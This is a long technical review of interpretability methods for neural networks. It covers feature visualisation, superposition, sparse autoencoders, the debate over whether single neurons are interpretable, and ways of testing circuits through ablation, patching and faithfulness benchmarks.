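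In a poster on the same work, Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network and generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), for example, used optimisation to visualise features in a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The dataset examples for one learned feature varied so widely that the paper found no common concept in them, but the optimised images consistently showed diagonal compositions. This suggests a hypothesis that the dataset examples alone did not, and an investigator could now test it by measuring whether the feature responds to diagonals in ordinary images.

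### Images closer to ordinary activity

Later methods try to keep the optimiser near the states that photographs produce. *Feature Accentuation* starts from a real photograph and maximises

activation − λ × (distance from the photograph's activations at a chosen layer).

The distance term discourages the optimiser from reaching a high activation through unusual internal processing. The study repeated the comparison of Geirhos and colleagues with a different correlation measure, and conventional visualisations again did poorly. With a moderate weight λ on the distance term, the accentuated images resembled photographs of their class more closely, on average, than those photographs resembled one another. With λ at zero, the images drifted towards ordinary visualisations. With λ very high, they matched photographs in early layers but less well in later ones.

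These scores are less impressive than they look, because the method starts from a photograph and explicitly rewards similar activations. The study's human test is a better guide to whether the images explain anything. The researchers chose photographs that activated a feature strongly but were unlike the feature's top dataset examples, and asked people which of two similar photographs would also activate it. People were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with dataset examples and 58.4% with accentuated images. The study reports a significant advantage for its method, but the standard errors were about five points, so the evidence is weak. Accentuation can also add things that were not in the photograph. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, parts of a bus appeared, although the original photograph had inhibited that class.

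MACO fixes only the strength of the waves that make up an image, so an image it produces can be natural in that respect but still be unnatural in others. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO on the grounds that it keeps images within the natural distribution. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) visualised output classes and checked how often the network assigned each image to the class it was meant to show.

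| Network | Fourier method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.5% | 9.2% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1% | 66.1% | 100.0% |
| Vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% |
| Vision transformer, 32-pixel patches | 17.0% | 24.9% | 89.6% |

The network often assigns an image optimised for one class to a different class, because raising one class's raw score does not stop other scores from rising further. Görgün and colleagues also found that the older methods added irrelevant features that led the network to unrelated answers.

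VITAL adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of reference images, rather than maximising an activation. The references are photographs of a class or image patches that strongly activate a unit. Suppose a channel's activations at four positions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 in the new image, but 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the references. VITAL pairs the values by rank and pushes 0.8 towards 0.2 and 0.7 towards 0.1. This discourages the repeated eyes and feathers of older visualisations, because real photographs rarely activate a detector everywhere at once. For internal units, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit, so that grass behind a bird doesn't appear in the visualisation of a beak detector.

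A test with a separate model supports the claim that VITAL's images are clearer. CLIP, which was trained on images and text, recognised the intended class in 66.6% of VITAL's images for ResNet-50, against 12.9% for MACO and 69.1% for real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, people's descriptions of VITAL's images also came closer to the correct class. All the methods, including VITAL, had trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

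A drawback of VITAL is that its pictures depend on the chosen photographs. Because the method imitates photographs, its pictures may include features that accompany an activation without causing it, which would lose the main advantage of optimisation over dataset examples. The weighting removes these features only to the extent that it accurately estimates how much each one contributes.

Another approach shows the range of images that activate a unit to a similar degree. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for images that differ as much as possible from a starting image while keeping the unit active. Most of the resulting images produced activations within the top 0.1% of those for natural images, so the method gives a broader view of the unit than a single activation-maximising image does. However, the input (0, 1.4) showed that an unnatural cause can still produce an activation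 within the normal range.

### Networks that a maximum describes better

Developers could also change the network instead of the picture, by limiting how fast a unit's activation can change, as the theorems suggest. In the example, P and Q both climb with a slope of 2. If the investigator knew that the slope never exceeded 1.5, the activation at x = 0.5 would have to lie between 0.25 and 0.75, which rules out both functions. With a limit of 1, the function could only be a straight line.

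*On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) describes training such networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. Their saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, were less noisy than those of ordinary networks and concentrated on the important parts of the image. This is encouraging, but a saliency map explains the response to one image, while a feature visualisation is supposed to describe a unit in general. The slope limit also has to be low compared with how much the unit's activation varies. Under a slope limit of 1, a unit whose activation rises by only 0.5 between x = 0 and x = 1 could still behave like a half-sized P or Q.

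Geirhos and colleagues looked for a related effect in InceptionV1. For 84 units, they started from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction during optimisation. Units with straighter paths over the first few steps tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle of the turns and the human scores. The relationship weakened when they included the whole path, and a second measure, the distance from a straight line between the first and last images, showed no significant relationship. They call the evidence preliminary and suggest training networks to be more linear, which would test whether straightness makes units easier to understand.

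## What a single neuron or learned feature represents

To trace how a network reached a decision, an investigator first has to choose which units of the network to follow. Single neurons would be the obvious choice if each one had a single function. For several years most researchers doubted that they did, and developed methods for finding better units. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped publish the early evidence against using single neurons, argued that this evidence had misled the field. Other researchers accept some of this argument and reject the rest.

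### Why a neuron may respond to unrelated things

The InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars is the standard example of a polysemantic unit. An investigator can't tell from its activation whether the network has detected a cat or a car, and any chain traced through the unit is ambiguous in the same way.

The leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed using very small networks. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has units by letting features share units. Each feature has its own direction, meaning a particular combination of activations, and the directions overlap a little.

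Three features can share two units, for example, if their directions point to the corners of a triangle:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network adds the directions of the features that are present. To recover a feature, a later unit multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results, and sets the sum to zero if it is negative.

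| Features present | Activations of the two units | Recovered values of features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 only | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 only | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

This works perfectly for one feature at a time and gets worse as more features occur together. Superposition is therefore useful only if most features are rare, which is plausible for language, since few passages mention any particular subject, such as Texas. The first unit changes its activation for all three features, so it looks polysemantic. The number of directions that barely overlap grows very quickly with layer size, so a few thousand units could in principle hold far more than a few thousand features.

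A unit can also be polysemantic without any superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reserves the term superposition for networks that represent more features than their activations have dimensions. Suppose two units have the activations h1 = f1 + f2 and h2 = f1 − f2. Both units respond to both features, but there is no superposition because there are only two features in two dimensions. The investigator can separate the features by looking along different axes, such as (h1 + h2)/2, which recovers f1 exactly. In other cases, a unit may only appear polysemantic because the investigator missed what its inputs have in common. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes that the cat and car unit detects a V shape found in both.

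### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is common, investigators need to recover the features from the mixture. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of features and uses only a few of them at a time. In its basic form it computes

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c) and x̂ = Df + b.

Here x is the list of activations from the model, f contains the strength of each feature in the dictionary, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of D is one feature's direction. W, D, b and c are numbers that training adjusts to minimise

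‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + f3 + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, a large dictionary could reconstruct the same activations in many ways. The penalty favours explanations that use few features, on the assumption that the model uses only a few at a time.

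Early results for learned features were encouraging. Cammarata recalls that in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median learned feature scored 12.

But the penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong a feature is. Suppose only one feature is present, with a true strength of 1. The autoencoder then minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimated strength is 0.9. Later designs reduce this error, for example by limiting how many features can be active instead of penalising their strength.

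A subtler distortion affects which features the dictionary contains. Suppose a model represents "Austin" and "city" as two directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1 whenever a text mentions Austin. Recording them separately incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single direction halfway between them can reconstruct the same activations with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Training therefore favors merging the two, and the autoencoder's "city" feature may then be inactive on Austin even though the model still represents Austin as a city. Researchers call this absorption. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the drawbacks of learned features, along with splitting, where one feature breaks up into several narrower ones. An investigator who traced an answer about Austin through such a dictionary could wrongly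 conclude that "city" played no part in it.

### What reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder's reconstruction of a language model's activations is never exact, and the missing part can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with the reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This estimate depends on extrapolation and covers the autoencoders of 2024. On the other hand, it concerns a single layer, while tracing a chain of features requires reconstructions at many layers at once.

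The standard measure of quality, the share of loss recovered, can hide this damage. A reply in the same discussion gives the hypothetical example of a model whose loss is 2 normally, 3 with the autoencoder inserted, and 13 if researchers erase the activations. The autoencoder then recovers (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or about 91%, of the loss, even though the rise from 2 to 3 means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls from about 14% to 5%.

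Some researchers add an "error" node to their circuits to carry whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The reconstruction and the error then add up to the network's original activations, but nobody knows what an error node represents.

Treating directions as features can also be misleading. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, that steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Two vectors that each worked for one task could also steer the model towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt looked for such vectors deliberately, so they may be rare in ordinary processing, but they show that a label for a direction can be wrong at a different strength or in combination with other directions.

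Sparse autoencoders have also done less well than expected in practical use. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than classifiers built from autoencoder features, including on prompts unlike those in training. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations with labelled examples. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority as a result. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, mentions a similar result on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, where sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines.

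These results are discouraging for detection, but they don't settle which units best explain a decision. A probe can show that a model's activations contain information without showing that the model uses it. Neurons also fall short as detectors. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested them on harmful text. They mostly beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

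### Splitting up the weights

Instead of looking for better units in the activations, researchers can look for them in the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that sparse autoencoders and similar tools describe a network with functions of a different form from its own, which makes it hard to relate their features to the weights that do the work. Their method, called VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

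W ≈ U1V1ᵀ + U2V2ᵀ + U3V3ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the direction V the incoming activations contain and outputs the direction U scaled by that amount. The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it still works if the features are in superposition.

A matrix can be split into a sum of pieces in infinitely many ways. Training favors a split in which each piece is simple and the network needs as few pieces as possible on any given input. A second network estimates a causal importance between 0 and 1 for every piece at every token. Where this value is 0, researchers should be able to remove the piece, fully or partly, without affecting the output. Removing the remainder, which is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the pieces, should not affect the output either.

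The strictest requirement is that the output must be preserved when any combination of unimportant pieces is removed. Suppose one piece raises a score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing only the first lowers the score by 3, but removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unused pieces together would miss their effects. VPD searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most and trains the decomposition to preserve the output when they are removed.

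Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They found the pieces about as interpretable as the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer, and less prone to splitting. VPD also works on attention layers, where they found computations spread over several attention heads, the parallel parts of such a layer. When they edited the pieces involved in predicting emoticons, the model's behaviour changed as they expected. These are impressive results for a small model, but the largest Gemma 3 model has about 400 times as many weights. VPD also relies on a learned network to determine which pieces matter, so researchers are still partly studying the model through a proxy.

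### The case for neurons

A neuron in a recent language model is slightly more complicated than the ReLU unit described earlier. It calculates two sums from its inputs and passes one of them, called the gate, through a function that is close to zero when the gate is strongly negative. It then multiplies the result by the other sum. That other sum can have either sign, so the neuron's output can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and describe each one separately.

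Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, suggest that about 90% of poles do one main job, and many of these also do related minor jobs. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the other 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two figures come from different models and standards, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much models or tools have improved.

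Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is rough, since it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it. At weaker activations, a neuron for the Titanic also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its responses looked unrelated until someone noticed that the next word was "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it only processed earlier text.

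The essay also reinterprets the circuit that first suggested superposition. In 2019 Olah and Cammarata found that InceptionV1's car detector seemed to spread its output over several dog detectors, and concluded that the network was storing "car" there for later units to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later unit reads that combination. This is a strong objection to the original example, because spreading a feature over several units is useful only if something can recover it. But it doesn't show that superposition is absent from other networks.

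Much of the disagreement about polysemantic neurons comes from describing them only by their inputs. A neuron in a language model multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that passes information from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied these contributions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, activates on seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" a more likely answer. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

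Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, where Cammarata works, ran the most detailed tests. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose MLP layers contain many small networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. To test whether the model's performance depends on the weak activations that make neurons hard to describe, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. A description that covers only a neuron's strong activations may therefore cover most of what the neuron contributes to the model's performance, though Bushnaq's warning about small changes in loss applies here too.

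The researchers then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the components that drive them and the components that use them. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in two main ways.

In the detection test, a judge model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This is a fairly easy test. If a neuron responds only to rivers in Colorado, the description "Colorado" is too broad, but it would rarely cause a mistake because random passages seldom mention Colorado.

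The simulation test is harder. A model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers replace the real values in the original network with these predictions. They then measure how much of the increase in loss from switching the neuron off the predictions reverse, as a share of the most the test could reverse. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that was reversible, the reported average of 73% would mean a reduction of about 0.006. Errors count for more when the network depends on the activation, so this test better measures whether the description is useful. However, it covers only the range where the neuron is strongly active. Describing one neuron this well also doesn't guarantee that the network would still work if thousands of neurons ran on simulated values at once.

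Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford University, had already compared neurons directly with sparse autoencoders. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, in which Llama 3.1 8B has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They looked for the smallest set of units that preserved this preference when they fixed the others at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect results, as few as with autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of the MLP layer as "neurons", which is partly why they favoured autoencoders. Each output mixes the contributions of all the hidden units, and circuits built from these outputs were about 100 times larger. Neurons should therefore be the standard baseline for any learned dictionary, at least on tasks like this one, although choosing between two forms of a verb is a narrow test.

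### How many neurons a model needs

The 92.2% figure comes from one model and one way of counting. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, it measured how many neurons were needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which use their whole network on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

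| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even the model that Goodfire tested looks less sparse when its neurons are counted differently. Tigges and colleagues left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. If that expert's neurons count as kept, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

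The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. It is unknown whether this also holds for Goodfire's model, because inneratom-ai has not run the test on it and the router in that model depends much less on which token it receives.

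This is consistent with the finding that about 200 neurons can control a verb. That experiment measured one preference and left the other neurons at their average values, while inneratom-ai set them to zero and required good predictions on all kinds of text. The neurons needed for one behaviour may be few enough to examine one by one, but a large model needs hundreds of thousands for a single token, which is too many to examine that way even if every one has an excellent description.

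Others accept that neurons are fairly readable but think that superposition occurs elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, which needs compression much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers per token. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the network would probably lose more by correcting the errors than it gained from superposition. She also points out that VPD found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons, though a layer that packed in extra computations should need more. That evidence comes from a small model, and her argument covers only well-trained networks that are close to full capacity.

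*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Both responded before Tigges and colleagues published their experiments, which answer part of Potts's complaint. Hilton's objection does not depend on whether the 90% figure is right, because an auditor can name a neuron's one main job while nobody knows how the network calculates when to activate it or what the rest of the network does with the result. Cammarata acknowledges that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

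### From descriptions to connections

Networks A and B, in the earlier example, had identical units but gave different outputs because their final weights differed. In a language model, an investigator with a good description of every neuron can't simply look up the missing weights, because most neurons affect each other through the residual stream. The strength of a direct connection between two neurons depends on how much the direction one writes to overlaps with the direction the other reads from.

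If the stream is in superposition, some of these overlaps are meaningless. Suppose one neuron writes feature 1 in the direction d1 from the triangle example, and a later neuron reads feature 2 in the direction d2. Multiplying the two directions gives a connection of −0.5, although the features are unrelated. The connection has no effect when feature 2 is absent, because the ReLU removes the negative value. When both features are present, it halves the second neuron's activation. An investigator reading the weights would find many such connections and could not tell from the descriptions which ones the network relies on.

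There are also more connections than neurons. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to preserve subject–verb agreement. When they started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections instead, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve more than 80% of the model's preference. Descriptions of MLP neurons also don't explain how attention moves information between words. When a neuron at the word "Dallas" affects an answer several words later, an attention layer has moved the information there.

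Even a set of neurons that seems to spell out a chain of reasoning can be misleading. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. They picked out 23, partly because their descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups leave out the other 234 neurons, so they give an incomplete account of how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. The researchers also strengthened or suppressed each group in turn. Suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capital of a different state, as the descriptions would suggest. The "state" group had equally sensible descriptions, but changing its activations did not alter the model's top answer.

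## How to test a proposed chain of connections

Sensible descriptions are not enough to establish a chain, as the "state" neurons in the Dallas example showed. Researchers have to change the chain's parts and measure the effect on the output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave it unfinished sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and break off at "John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They measured the model's preference by the logit difference, the raw score for "Mary" minus the raw score for "John". This difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

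### Ablation and patching

To ablate a component, an investigator runs the network normally, runs it again with that component's activation replaced and the later layers recomputed, and compares the two outputs. The result depends on the replacement value. Suppose a component's activation h is 12 on sentences that repeat a name and 10 on all others, the two kinds of sentence are equally common, and the rest of the network computes h − 10. The output is then 2 on a sentence with a repeated name.

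| Replacement for h | Value | New output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 12 |
| Average over all sentences | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation from a sentence without a repeated name | 10 | 0 | 2 |

These are three different scores for the same component on the same sentence. Zero ablation gives the largest score because it removes both the information about the name and the constant 10 that the rest of the network relies on. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and instead used averages from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. These averages kept the grammatical information but not the information about which name was repeated.

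The last row of the table is an example of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a second sentence, such as one with different names, and save the activations.
3. Run the original sentence again, but give one component its saved activation from the second sentence.
4. Let the later layers recompute, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

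A large fall means the answer depended on what the component contributed. The investigator can also run the model on the second sentence and restore one original activation, to see whether that component is enough to bring the answer back.

Neither version shows which route an effect takes. If a component raises the score for "Mary" by 4 directly and lowers it by 3 through a later component, patching it measures only the net effect of 1. Path patching separates the routes by changing only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver. The investigator computes the input the receiver would get if the sender had its activation from the second sentence and every other attention head kept its original activation. The investigator then reruns the original sentence with only that input changed, letting everything after the receiver recompute.

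Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They found three "name mover" heads that copy a name into the answer, four heads that reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, and earlier heads that detect the repetition. A few heads make the correct answer less likely. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

If the model really relies on detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should lead it to make more mistakes. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about Mary, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. This is good evidence for the algorithm but little evidence about which heads carry it out, and the researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

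### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is one of three criteria that Wang and colleagues proposed for a circuit. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) the average when the researchers ablate everything outside the circuit C. The circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For their circuit of 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

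A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Consider a small network with two inputs:

y = (a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1), with a = b = 1.

| Removed | Calculation | y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 − 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| a and b | 0 − 0 | 0 |

Suppose either of two inputs, a and b, is enough to produce the whole output. Removing one input at a time suggests that neither matters. Removing both and then restoring one suggests that the restored input is responsible for the whole output. Both tests are accurate, but neither alone reveals that the inputs are interchangeable. A circuit containing only a or only b is perfectly faithful.

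Completeness rules out these circuits by requiring the circuit C and the model M to stay similar when researchers remove the same components from both. |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| must be small for every set K of components in the circuit. Removing a from the circuit that contains only a leaves nothing, so the output is 0. Removing a from the full network leaves b, so the output is 1, and this difference shows that the circuit is missing something.

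Minimality requires that for each component v, there is some set K of other components such that removing v substantially changes the circuit's output once K is gone. In the circuit with both inputs, removing a makes no difference while b is present, but lowers the output from 1 to 0 once b is gone. The same is true of b with respect to a, so both inputs belong in the circuit.

Checking completeness takes a lot of computation because it covers every possible K. A circuit of 30 components has 2³⁰ subsets, so testing them all on a single prompt would take about 1.07 billion runs, or more than 12 days at a thousand runs a second. Testing only pairs takes 435 runs but would miss redundancy among three interchangeable components.

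Wang and colleagues therefore tested a sample of sets. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit failed this strictest version of their test. The sets that exposed the failure usually mixed heads from several groups in ways nobody could interpret.

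### Backup components

When they removed all three name movers at once, they were surprised to find that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun copying the name instead, which was one source of incompleteness. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers". They suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but they did not test this.

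A backup b = 1 − a, with output y = a + b, models these heads more closely than the inputs a and b that are both always active. Normally a is 1 and b is 0. Removing a turns b on, so y stays at 1 and a appears useless. If the investigator removes a and also holds b at its usual value of 0, y falls to 0, which reveals the role of a.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to GPT-2 small. When they scored each group of heads alone, the backups (0.74) looked more important than the name movers (0.14). When they averaged over many tests that patched several heads together or held later heads at their usual values, the order reversed, and the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Holding components at their usual values does not help with the first example, because b's usual value of 1 keeps the output at 1. Only removing a and b together reveals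 their effect there.

### States the model never meets

Ablation can also mislead by putting the network into a state that no input produces. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns of this when activations are replaced with zeros or noise. Replacing them with an average can cause the same problem. In the earlier table, h is always 10 or 12, so setting it to 11 puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also points out that using an average activation doesn't give the same result as trying many real activations and averaging their effects, unless the rest of the network responds linearly.

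Patching uses activation values that do occur, but it can combine them in ways that never occur. Suppose two activations h1 and h2 are always equal, both 0 or both 1, and a later unit computes 5·ReLU(h1 − h2), so it outputs 0 on every input. Copying h1 = 1 from another run while h2 stays at 0 activates the unit and raises the output by 5. The investigator would conclude that h1 has a large effect, although the connection responsible never operates in normal use.

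*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. Some of these results may still be right, because the rest of the network may ignore the difference. Researchers also disagree about how often dormant pathways cause problems in practice. To help settle this, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes a real model and adds pathways that stay inactive on the benchmark prompts. Since the investigators know what they added, they can check which interventions give misleading results and whether a proposed warning sign detects them.

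The choice of replacement also affects how whole circuits are evaluated, because faithfulness is measured by ablating everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that apparently trivial changes in the ablation method alter the scores considerably. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. A faithfulness score such as 87% is therefore hard to interpret unless the ablation method is reported with it.

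Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), at Guide Labs, propose two conditions for a faithful explanation in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The first is agreement. Before an intervention, the explanation predicts how much the output score will change, and the prediction must be within a chosen tolerance ξ of the change that actually occurs:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.

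In the example with two interchangeable inputs, removing either a or b alone doesn't change the output, so each gets a score of 0. If the scores are added, the predicted effect of removing both is also 0. The output actually falls by 1, so this explanation fails for any tolerance below 1.

The second condition is validity, which requires that training prepared the model for the altered states. Replacing a word with a blank is a questionable test for a model that was not trained on blanks. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked words, so a masked word is an ordinary input for it. The model also passes its predictions through a layer that adds up the contributions of labelled concepts, which makes the effect of changing one contribution easy to calculate.

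These conditions distinguish a wrong prediction from an unfair test. But training on masked words prepares a model for missing words, not for missing attention heads. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to explain every head or neuron. For changes to concepts, they count an edit as valid if it stays within the range of observed activations. That may not be enough, because in the example with h1 and h2, each value was ordinary and only the combination was new.

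### Automated search and its scores

Finding a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the search. The direct method patches every component, or every connection between components, and keeps those with the largest effects. Each patch needs a separate run.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

estimated effect = (new activation − original activation) × gradient.

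The estimate can be badly wrong when the gradient changes between the original and patched values. If the output is max(0, a − 1) and patching moves a from 0.5 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 2. The gradient at a = 0.5 is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two values. The gradients at the midpoints of five equal steps are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.8. Multiplying this average by the change in a, 2.5, gives the correct effect of 2.

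A different approach learns a mask, which assigns each connection a number for how much of it to keep. Training adjusts these numbers to preserve the model's output while removing as many connections as possible.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *MIB*, to compare these methods. It defines faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference for the circuit C, the full network N, or the network with everything ablated (∅). If these are 2, 4 and −4, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. The value can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that oppose the correct answer. The benchmark measures f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and averages the distance from 1 over circuit size. A score of 0 is best.

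| Search method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with averages as replacements | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
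| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

The best methods do far better than random choice, and on the simpler tasks they have little room to improve by this measure. Circuits found using average activations do worse, partly because the benchmark itself patches in activations from other prompts. Exact patching does surprisingly badly on Qwen. This may be because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. They also point out that it tests each connection separately, so it can miss what happens when several change together.

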